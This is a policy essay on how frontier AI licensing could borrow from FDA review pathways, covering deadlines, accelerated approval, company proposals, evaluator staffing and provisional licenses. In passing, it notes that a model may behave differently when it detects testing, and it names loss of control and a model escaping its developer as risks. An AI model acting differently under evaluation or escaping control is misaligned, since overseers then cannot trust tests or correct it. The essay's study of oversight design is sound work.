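But accountability does not have to take that long. The CPUC approved Waymo's Los Angeles extension in 42 days, with a written decision that opponents were free to appeal. It could move quickly because it already had a standard and Waymo knew what to submit. Officials have to write a standard only once, before applications arrive, so writing it need not lengthen each review. A standard might also have shortened the Fable dispute, in which Anthropic first had to find out what the government objected to.

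A standard that developers could enforce in court would probably slow reviews in another way, because officials who may have to defend a refusal before a judge need better evidence than officials who make a telephone call, and would run more tests to get it. The tests of 2026 were also narrow. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, which testers can check fairly quickly by seeing whether a model finds a working exploit. A license that also covered biological weapons, or a model's tendency to evade human control, would require slower and less conclusive tests.

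Both developers made changes that satisfied officials within three weeks, so neither case shows how the government would handle a model that remained dangerous after its developer tried to fix it. A developer that disputed the evidence, or could not remove the dangerous ability without ruining the product, would have been harder to handle. The 13 days are best treated as a minimum for a cyber review of a cooperative company, and a formal license with a wider scope would probably take longer.

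## What faster drug review gained and lost

The government reviewed GPT-5.6 in 13 days, but without the published standard, written reasons and appeals that a formal license would bring. The FDA has spent more than thirty years trying to speed up a process that has all three. It has set itself deadlines, advised companies earlier, accepted weaker evidence for initial approval and, since 2025, promised some decisions within two months. These methods save time in different ways and carry different risks, though they are often all called "fast-track approval".

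### What each pathway speeds up

| Pathway | Began | What it speeds up | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard review | 1992 | Nothing; this is the baseline | 10 months (12 until 1997) |
| Priority review | 1992 | The FDA's deadline | 6 months |
| Fast track | 1997 | Contact with the FDA, and submission in parts | None of its own |
| Breakthrough therapy | 2012 | The same, plus senior staff's advice on trials | None of its own |
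| Accelerated approval | 1992 | The evidence needed before sale | None of its own |
| National priority voucher | 2025 | The FDA's deadline, with closer contact | 1 to 2 months |

Priority review is for drugs that treat serious conditions and would significantly improve on existing treatments. The company submits the same evidence as under standard review, and the FDA moves the application up its queue. For entirely new drugs, the review period now starts after a 60-day check of the application, so companies wait about eight months under priority review or twelve under standard review.

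Fast track and breakthrough status mostly save time before the FDA's formal review period begins. Companies can submit an application in sections as they finish them, which the FDA calls rolling review, so officials can start reading before the last trial results arrive. Early advice from the FDA also makes companies less likely to run the wrong trial and have to run another.

Only accelerated approval changes what a company must prove before it can sell a drug. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be the share of patients whose tumors shrink, rather than how long patients live. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

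A drug can use several of these pathways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. The FDA granted accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020, and 36 of them also had breakthrough status, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

Human trials typically take five to ten years, as Cohen, Gurun and Li note in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020). A ten-month review is therefore 8% to 14% of the combined time for trials and review. California's agencies accounted for a similar share, about 15%, of the robotaxi companies' wait. Even an instant decision on a drug would save less than a year. Accelerated approval can save several years, because the company runs its longest trial after the drug goes on sale.

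### Deadlines and drug safety

Before 1992 the FDA had no binding deadlines for new drugs. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it collect fees from drug companies in return for a promise to decide most applications on time. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines alone don't explain the shorter review times. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

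In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues published a study suggesting that the deadlines had made drugs less safe. Of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later received a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. The rate was 3% for drugs that it approved at other times.

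The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That July, Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

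Those rates correspond to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so missing four or five warnings was a serious error. The corrected gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 18 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true difference could be small. The two sides also seem to have measured the deadline differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, not a vast majority.

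The 2012 follow-up has much stronger evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. It covers 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such surge at six months before the deadline existed. When the standard deadline moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the surge in standard approvals moved with it, a pattern that is hard to explain by anything but the deadline.

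To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 newer drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. If 5% of other drugs received a boxed warning, about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline would. The researchers suspect that officials ran short of time at the end of a review, when they should have been settling the label's warnings and the plans for managing the drug's risks.

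Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. But the comparison group also includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which should have been the most difficult. If the FDA used the extra time to deal with those drugs' problems, that would support Carpenter's explanation.

Two studies by FDA staff found no such link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 data contain clear errors and omit obvious confounding factors, and that the relationship is "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they correct for both. Mezher's *FDA Officials* (2017) describes a study by a separate FDA team of more than 200 drugs, of which 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. How close to its deadline a drug was approved predicted neither outcome. Both teams were defending their own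 agency's decisions, but the FDA had been partly right about the data once before.

Researchers outside this dispute have found some support for Carpenter. A Yale study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 found higher rates of later safety problems among those approved near a deadline (BenefitsPRO, 2017). Cohen and colleagues looked at informal deadlines. The FDA made about 15% of its approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected from an even spread. No rule requires a December decision, so officials probably wanted to finish pending work before the year ended. Drugs that regulators approved just before the ends of years and months, or before major holidays, had significantly more adverse effects.

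The deadlines don't seem to have made drugs as a whole less safe. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in boxed warning rates between drugs from before and after the 1992 law. There could still be a problem among last-minute approvals, especially if the new reviewers improved the rest of the work. A rushed approval may also do more good than harm when the drug is valuable. None of these studies measured how much patients gained from earlier access.

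### Decisions in one to two months

The FDA announced its national priority vouchers in June 2025 and awarded the first nine that October. Each voucher applies to one product, and the FDA promises a decision one to two months after it receives a complete application. The product must serve one of five national priorities, which include unmet medical needs, lower prices and manufacturing in the United States. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the usual review team still makes a recommendation, a panel of senior officials discusses it, and the legal standard for approval stays the same. The FDA can also extend the review if, for example, it finds violations at a factory.

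By November 12, 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, as McGovern reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). Several were approved at least eight months earlier than they otherwise would have been. They include the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

It is too early to say whether the FDA missed any safety problems. It approved its first voucher drug only in December 2025. Among the accelerated cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 that later needed a safety action, such as a new warning, the median time to the first one was 2.2 years. There are also only 12 voucher drugs. Even if each had a 10% chance of eventually receiving a boxed warning, there would be a 28% chance that none did.

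Critics object to both the speed of the reviews and the choice of drugs. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Opponents argued in a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026) that such a short review endangers consumers and that political priorities had influenced which drugs were chosen. Some vouchers drew scrutiny because they went to companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* also raises doubts about the program's transparency and legal basis. The complaint about favoritism is similar to the Center for American Progress's complaint about the informal review of AI models.

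The program may have ended when Marty Makary, the commissioner who started it, left in May 2026. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. Career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine drugs still waiting, according to McGovern.

Any review that depends on senior officials' personal attention is hard to extend to every drug. The FDA receives between 100 and 150 applications for new drugs a year, too many for its leaders to sit down and discuss each one. Unless the agency hires more reviewers, moving one drug to the front of the queue also moves others back. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib held a voucher, but the senior panel never vetted it. Its review took about as long as usual for a breakthrough cancer drug, so some of the speed was available without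 the program.

### Earlier access through accelerated approval

AIDS was the main reason for accelerated approval. In the late 1980s, activists protested that people with HIV were dying while the FDA waited for evidence that drugs prolonged life. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, responds to treatment within weeks, but a difference in deaths can take years to appear.

The pathway worked well for the HIV drug indinavir. The FDA approved it in March 1996, 42 days after receiving the application, because the drug lowered viral load and raised the number of immune cells. Within a year, a trial of 1,156 patients had shown that adding indinavir to two older drugs roughly halved the risk of AIDS or death, from 11% to 6%. Combinations like this one were the main reason the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, so many more people would have died if the FDA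 had waited for that trial.

The leukemia drug imatinib, or Gleevec, had similar success. The FDA approved it in May 2001, less than eleven weeks after the application, because it restored normal blood counts in most patients. In a later trial, about 85% of those who started on it were alive after eight years.

According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the FDA granted 167 accelerated approvals for particular uses of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, it had converted 102 (61%) to full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

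These figures allow a crude comparison. Added up across all uses, the 102 successes gave patients about 316 years of earlier access, assuming patients would otherwise have waited for full approval. The 31 failures left drugs on sale for about 119 years without adequate evidence. The gain is more than two and a half times the loss, but the calculation treats medians as averages, ignores how many patients took each drug, and gives a drug that adds two weeks of life the same weight as imatinib.

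Full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer, because the confirming trial may measure something else, such as how long the cancer takes to grow. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses from 2012 to 2020. The FDA had verified a benefit for 51 of them (57%), but there was evidence of longer survival for only 27 (30%). For 30 there was no such evidence, and for the other 33 the effect on survival was unknown.

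The median time to full approval for cancer drugs was 2.2 years when the later trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Part of the gap is statistical. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works half as well needs about four times as many patients. Companies also have less reason to hurry when they expect poor results and can sell the drug in the meantime.

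*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 of which had passed the time limit for their trials. Of the 31 approved uses withdrawn by August 2025, 23 had originally been approved based on trials with no comparison group. These 23 stayed approved for an average of five years, and one for ten.

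The safety record is harder to interpret. Of the 52 accelerated cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) later needed some safety action, but most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label. The 32% rate in the Yale study of all new drugs doesn't appear to include such additions. If only boxed warnings, public safety notices and withdrawals count, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) were affected. This doesn't show that accelerated drugs are safer, because the two groups differ in other ways. Within its own sample, the Yale study found more problems among accelerated approvals than among the other drugs.

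### Makena, from approval to withdrawal

Makena was a weekly hormone injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA treated the timing of birth as a surrogate for the real aim, healthier babies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
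| November 2009 | The company starts enrolling women in a larger trial |
| February 3, 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the larger trial has failed |
| October 29, 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal |
| October 5, 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal; the company asks for a hearing |
| October 17–19, 2022 | The hearing takes place; advisers vote 14–1 against keeping the drug on the market |
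| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

In the larger trial, with about 1,700 women, 11% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier. Makena had been on sale for eight years by then, and it stayed on sale for another four. Its first distributor had set the price at $1,500 an injection, although pharmacies had been mixing the same hormone for $10 to $20.

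The approval slowed the trial. American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the company recruited most of its volunteers abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. Makena's defenders argued that these women had a much lower risk of premature birth than the Americans in the first trial, and that the drug might still work for women at high risk. The objection was reasonable, but it meant that nine years of work had not settled the question for everyone.

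Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirming trial under way before approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. The FDA can also withdraw a drug through a faster procedure, with written appeals and a meeting in place of a full hearing. Requiring an early start would not have helped with Makena, whose trial began 15 months before approval. The new withdrawal procedure might have, because two and a half of the last four years passed between the proposal to withdraw the drug and the final decision.

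### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI. They point out that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and that those harms could spread far beyond the user. Different companies may also train, host, adapt and sell the same model, whereas a drug usually has one manufacturer to hold responsible. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation for frontier models, but it too lists measures that governments should pursue first.

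The FDA's faster pathways have depended on five conditions to work as well as they have. The first is that the product stays the same. The drug in a confirming trial is the one patients are already taking, and it will probably still be on sale when the results arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new flagship model about every 70 days, so a study that took 3.1 years, the median for cancer drugs, would report on a model about fifteen generations old. Comparing each update with the last approved version deals with part of this problem, but models would still be replaced just as quickly, so provisional licenses for AI would need much faster ways to confirm that a model is safe.

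Accelerated approval also needs a surrogate with a known connection to the outcome. Doctors had good reason to think that less HIV in the blood meant fewer deaths, and they could check within a year. Even so, 23% of the accelerated cancer approvals that have reached a final result ended in withdrawal. For AI, the surrogate would be a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the outcome would be actual harm. Nobody has decades of data connecting the two, and a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

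A regulator could fix this for some risks. Cyberattacks are common enough that it could compare models' test scores with what attackers later did with those models, and improve the tests. It could not do the same for engineered pandemics or a model that escapes human control, because those events are so rare, and potentially so terrible, that waiting for outcomes would defeat the purpose of a license.

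A drug approval also names a patient group. Makena was for women with a previous premature birth, and the dispute over its second trial shows why it matters to test a product in the right people. A model on general release has all kinds of users, including some who will look for ways to do harm. Restricting access creates something like a patient group. When Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations, a regulator can at least ask who they are and what they will do with it. This only helps with limited releases, and most developers want a license for general release.

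Drug regulation depends above all on the fact that a drug mainly harms the person who takes it, though there are exceptions such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A patient with a fatal cancer can reasonably accept an uncertain drug, and this is much of the moral case for accelerated approval. People harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease that an AI model helped create never accepted the risk, and may never have used the model. Small early trials also protect the public less when the product is an AI model, because a dangerous drug given to 20 volunteers can injure 20 people, while a single user of a dangerous model might injure thousands. I don't see how the design of a license could fix this, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before a model's release than the FDA requires for a cancer drug.

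A frontier AI model is easier to withdraw than a drug, as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours of a government order, whereas Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed. A law could preserve most of that speed by allowing an immediate temporary suspension, with a hearing soon afterwards. If the weights are published or stolen, however, an approval based on weak evidence can't be reversed in practice, so accelerated approval is a poor precedent for open models.

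Extra reviewers and rolling submission don't depend on any of these conditions, so they are the easiest parts of drug regulation to copy. But they would probably save less time in AI. A drug company spends years on trials, and the FDA can read the early results while later trials continue. An AI developer may finish its safety tests only weeks before release, so officials would have little to read early.

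## Reviewing each AI model against a deadline

If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. OpenAI has proposed that an AI developer be allowed to release its model if the government misses its deadline. Both rules are meant to produce prompt decisions, but a shortage of reviewers delays products under the FDA's rule and would allow the release of unreviewed models under OpenAI's. The American proposals of 2026 differ mostly on what happens when a deadline passes and on who, if anyone, could refuse a release.

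### What a deadline rule has to settle

The review period could start when a developer files its application or when it gives testers a working model. If filing is enough, a developer could apply while it is still training the model and leave officials only a few days with the finished version. The law also has to deal with late changes, because a developer that alters its model on day 25 of a 30-day review leaves officials five days to test the version customers will get.

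The law has to specify whether the review clock stops while the developer answers testers' questions. If it keeps running, a developer gains by answering slowly, but if it stops every time, officials can extend the review by asking more questions. A 30-day review with three ten-day stops takes 60 days, about as long as the gap between flagship models, and the regulator could still report that it had met its deadline. One stop per review, for a single list of questions, would be a reasonable compromise.

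There are three basic rules for what happens when time runs out.

| Rule | Effect | Who bears the cost of a slow regulator | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The developer may release the model | The public | Nobody has checked the model |
| Deemed refusal | The developer must appeal or apply again | The developer and its customers | Officials can refuse by doing nothing |
| Extension | The review continues for a set period | The developer, up to a limit | Extensions become routine |

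These rules matter little unless someone can refuse permission before the deadline. If the regulator has that power, the developer has to sue to get its model released. If a court has it, the government has to sue to keep the model off the market, and any delay in preparing the case helps the developer.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. Evaluation would become mandatory only once CAISI had built up enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

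Under OpenAI's proposal, neither CAISI nor anyone else could block a release, however bad the findings, so the review would not be a license. Congress would set a time limit for the review, but OpenAI doesn't suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the limit for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release its model without penalty. A developer that ignored a damning evaluation would risk its reputation and perhaps a later lawsuit, but if CAISI ran out of time, there might not be any findings to publish.

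Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, finds the document much better than he had expected but warns that the implementation details will matter a lot. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, is more critical of the deadline. She calls the arrangement "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and points out that it would bind developers least when CAISI is busiest. She suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

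### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which argues that there should ultimately be some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The framework offers lawmakers options that they can combine, and does not require each model to wait for a decision. It is more tentative than Khan's description of it as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail.

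Under these options, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator to examine its models. A government agency could act if the documents were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases, so the main penalty for a dangerous model would often be a delay to the developer's next release.

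OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI ran out of time, whereas Anthropic's framework would give the government grounds to act against the developer if an evaluator had too little time. Anthropic's rule is fair when the developer caused the problem by granting access late. It is harder to justify when there are too few qualified evaluators, as Anthropic acknowledges is the case today.

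Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any penalty. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A missed deadline would then lead to release, as under OpenAI's blueprint, but the deadline would apply only after an evaluator had reported a problem and the government had acted on it.

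In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page text never names the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a spokesperson confirmed that it was Anthropic's (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Under the bill, outside evaluators would assess covered models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

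The 72 hours are quick, but the 180-day evaluation cycle is slow. A model released at a random point in the cycle would wait 90 days on average for its next scheduled evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI replace their flagship models about every 70 days, so evaluators who followed only that schedule would often reach a flagship after its successor had come out.

The draft also makes it harder to stop a model than the framework suggested. The framework would let the agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe. Under the draft, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to make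 its own detailed case, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Requiring a judge has some merit. The Commerce Department gave no specific reasons for its June export controls on Anthropic's models, and a court would have asked for some. But a judge can demand evidence without applying a test that few models would meet before doing serious damage. A newly released model may pose a large risk that is not imminent, since an attacker could take months to use it.

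Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the company put the framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it in that form, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on overriding state laws. That revision would not change the procedure for suspending a model, although Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

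### Bills in Congress

In September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to models. That is 60% to 65% of the median gap between flagship releases, but access alone does not require a developer to wait or let officials refuse a release after the 45 days. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a court could take a model off the market for 45 days.

Cruz was meanwhile negotiating another bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The developer would have to sue, which reverses the burden in Anthropic's draft. The negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government should have.

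Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get officials' approval before releasing a model, so a lack of response would have the same effect as a refusal. A deadline would change that only if the law also made approval automatic if officials missed it.

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in the House in November, is narrower. It would bring in outside checks and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

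| Proposal | When outsiders examine a model | Who could stop it | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before release, within a legal time limit | Nobody | The developer can release it when time runs out |
| Anthropic's framework | At regular intervals | An agency or a court, depending on the option | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Every 180 days | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The model stays available |
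| MONITOR Act | Before release | The regulator | The model stays off the market |

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required separate permits for AI hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Developers would have needed a new permit for each substantial change, though a fast-track exemption would have covered uses that did not need the full process. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, who called the bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it.

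Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If they decided it did, they might not allow refusal by default. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court to stop it, within a short and definite period. A law modeled on that rule would look more like Anthropic's draft than like the MONITOR Act, although it could set a much lower bar for stopping a model.

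### What evaluators need

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and estimates that a House draft bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Computing would take up less of this budget than one might expect, because testers run models but don't have to train them. Hiring people who understand frontier models is harder, because the companies that make them pay far more than the government does. Half the budget would pay for 100 evaluators, or ten teams of ten, at $500,000 each including overheads, if CAISI could find them.

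OpenAI proposes giving CAISI the flexible hiring powers that Congress granted for the government's semiconductor program. Khan replies that these would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. The best candidates would also come from the companies whose models they would test, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest.

Nobody has established how many days a serious evaluation takes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, when a 30-day review would have been over. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is surely part of the explanation. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said the same month that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's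 o3 and expected that more effort would get better performance out of the model. A short test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger in that time is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 doesn't show whether other risks can be reviewed as quickly, because the government was mainly concerned with cyber capabilities. Testers checking whether a model can help someone make biological weapons cannot simply try out its instructions, and Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. Officials would therefore have to decide what to do when a review reached its deadline with an inconclusive result. They could refuse the license, or treat the absence of clear evidence of danger as good enough.

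Before a model is finished, a regulator can write its tests, run them on the developer's current model for comparison, and set up secure computers. It can also arrange security clearances and access to classified data, which Khan thinks could be among the hardest parts of the job. Monitors who worked inside the company would know its systems before an application arrived. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law requiring independent monitors at all such companies. But the most important results have to come from the final model with its final safeguards.

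Starting early also helps the regulator less than the developer, because it shortens the delay to the release but keeps the review team busy for just as long. Early work reduces the number of teams needed only if it shortens the whole review, for example by replacing manual tests with automated ones.

### Five developers and a fixed number of teams

Suppose five developers each finish a flagship model every 60 days and the law gives the regulator 30 days to review each model. A review takes one team the full 30 days, so a team must be free on the day the application arrives. Teams do not start reviews they cannot finish on time, so if none is free that day, the developer releases its model unreviewed when the 30 days are up.

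The regulator receives an application every 12 days on average, or about 30 a year. Three teams can cover the average workload of 5 × 30 / 60 = 2.5 teams, but whether they are enough depends on when the applications arrive.

| Teams | Deemed approvals if applications are evenly spaced | If they arrive at random | If all five arrive on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 71% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 60% |
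| 3 | 0% | 28% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 7% | 0% |

When applications are evenly spaced, two teams take two models and miss the third, over and over. For random arrivals, the share comes from a formula that engineers developed to work out how many telephone calls would find every line busy. If *a* is the average workload and *k* the number of teams, the share of applications that find no free team is

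(*a*ᵏ / *k*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵏ/*k*!).

With *a* = 2.5 and *k* = 3, this is 2.60 / 9.23, or 28%.

Deemed approval would therefore be routine with two teams and common with three, even though three could handle the average workload. Six teams would reduce the random figure to just under 3%, but each would spend only about 40% of its time on reviews. They could spend the rest improving the tests or monitoring models already on sale. A legislature looking for savings might still conclude that the regulator had twice as many staff as it needed.

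Releases often come in bunches, as they did in July 2026. Developers might also bunch them on purpose, because a company worried about its results would do best to apply when every review team was busy. The regulator could choose which models to review instead of taking them in order, but it would then need to know which were most dangerous before testing them.

A longer deadline would help. If all five applications arrived on the same day and the law allowed 60 days, three teams could review three models in the first 30 days and the other two in the next 30. All five models would be reviewed, but two developers would wait a full release interval. Shorter reviews would help even more. If automation cut each review to 15 days and applications arrived at random times, three teams would miss fewer than 10% of them.

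A sensible definition of material change also reduces the workload. If developers needed a new review only every 100 days, as in the earlier example where gains are measured from the last approved version, the average workload would fall to 1.5 teams. With 30-day reviews and random arrivals, three teams would still miss 13% of applications, and these would not necessarily be for the safer models.

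Under refusal by default, or unlimited extensions, a shortage would create a queue. Two teams can complete about 24 reviews a year against 30 applications, so the backlog would grow by six models a year. After a year, a new applicant would wait about three months for a team to start its review. Some developers would presumably release fewer models as the queue lengthened, and it might stop growing once they found the wait barely tolerable.

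### Whether a deadline leaves a gate or a notice period

Critics of deadlines say that automatic approval reduces licensing to a notice requirement. The developer tells the government what it intends to release, waits 30 days and releases it. A regulator with too few staff can't object in time, and one with doubts but no proof may find it easier to let the deadline pass than to defend a refusal. The deadline would also put pressure on reviewers who did finish in time, as deadlines have at the FDA.

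A notice period can still be a real check if officials can extend it and block the planned action. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, and can then sue to block the deal. Most mergers go through without a challenge, but companies take the process seriously and sometimes abandon a deal because of it. OpenAI's blueprint includes the notice but doesn't let the government extend the wait or sue to block the release. Anthropic's draft lets the government sue, under a demanding test, but does not make the developer wait first.

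Under refusal by default, a developer cannot sell its model until officials have reviewed it, so it has good reason to support a larger budget for them and to submit clear evidence early. Under automatic approval, the developer loses nothing when the regulator is short of staff and may even benefit. Drug companies accepted the user fees of 1992 because slow reviews were keeping their products off the market. They probably would not have paid if a missed deadline had meant automatic approval.

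However, refusal by default also rewards officials for doing nothing, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one. They could also hold back a company that the president disliked without issuing a refusal that it could challenge, which is a plausible worry after the unexplained export controls of June 2026. Developers would need a right to ask a court to order a decision, and the regulator would have to publish how long each application had waited.

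The default could depend on how easily the government could reverse a mistake. If a model runs on the developer's own servers and scores no higher than the last approved version on a standard set of dangerous-capability tests, automatic approval after 30 days is a tolerable risk, because the developer can withdraw the model if a problem appears. A model with published weights, or one that scores markedly higher on those tests, should need explicit approval. The regulator could run the standard tests in the first week and then assign its teams to the models that need a full review.

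Many flagships would fall into that group, since developers release them because they are more capable. The regulator would still need enough teams to review most of them. But if it fell behind, the models that went through without a full review would be the ones it could most easily take back.

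## Provisional licenses for AI models

If tests are still inconclusive at the deadline, a regulator could grant a provisional license, which would let the developer release the model to some users for a limited time while the missing evidence comes in. The FDA does something similar for cancer drugs under accelerated approval. The public would get new models sooner than under a long review, and the regulator would keep some control. But the developer may replace the model before the evidence is due.

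### What a provisional license contains

A provisional license has four terms. The table gives an example of each for a 90-day license, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence at entry | Scores below a set ceiling on standard dangerous-capability tests, and proof that the developer can shut the model off within an hour |
| Limits while it lasts | At most 10,000 identified users, access only through the developer's servers, and human approval before the model spends money or changes anyone's systems |
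| Evidence owed | By day 75, a report on attempted misuse, serious incidents and outside testing |
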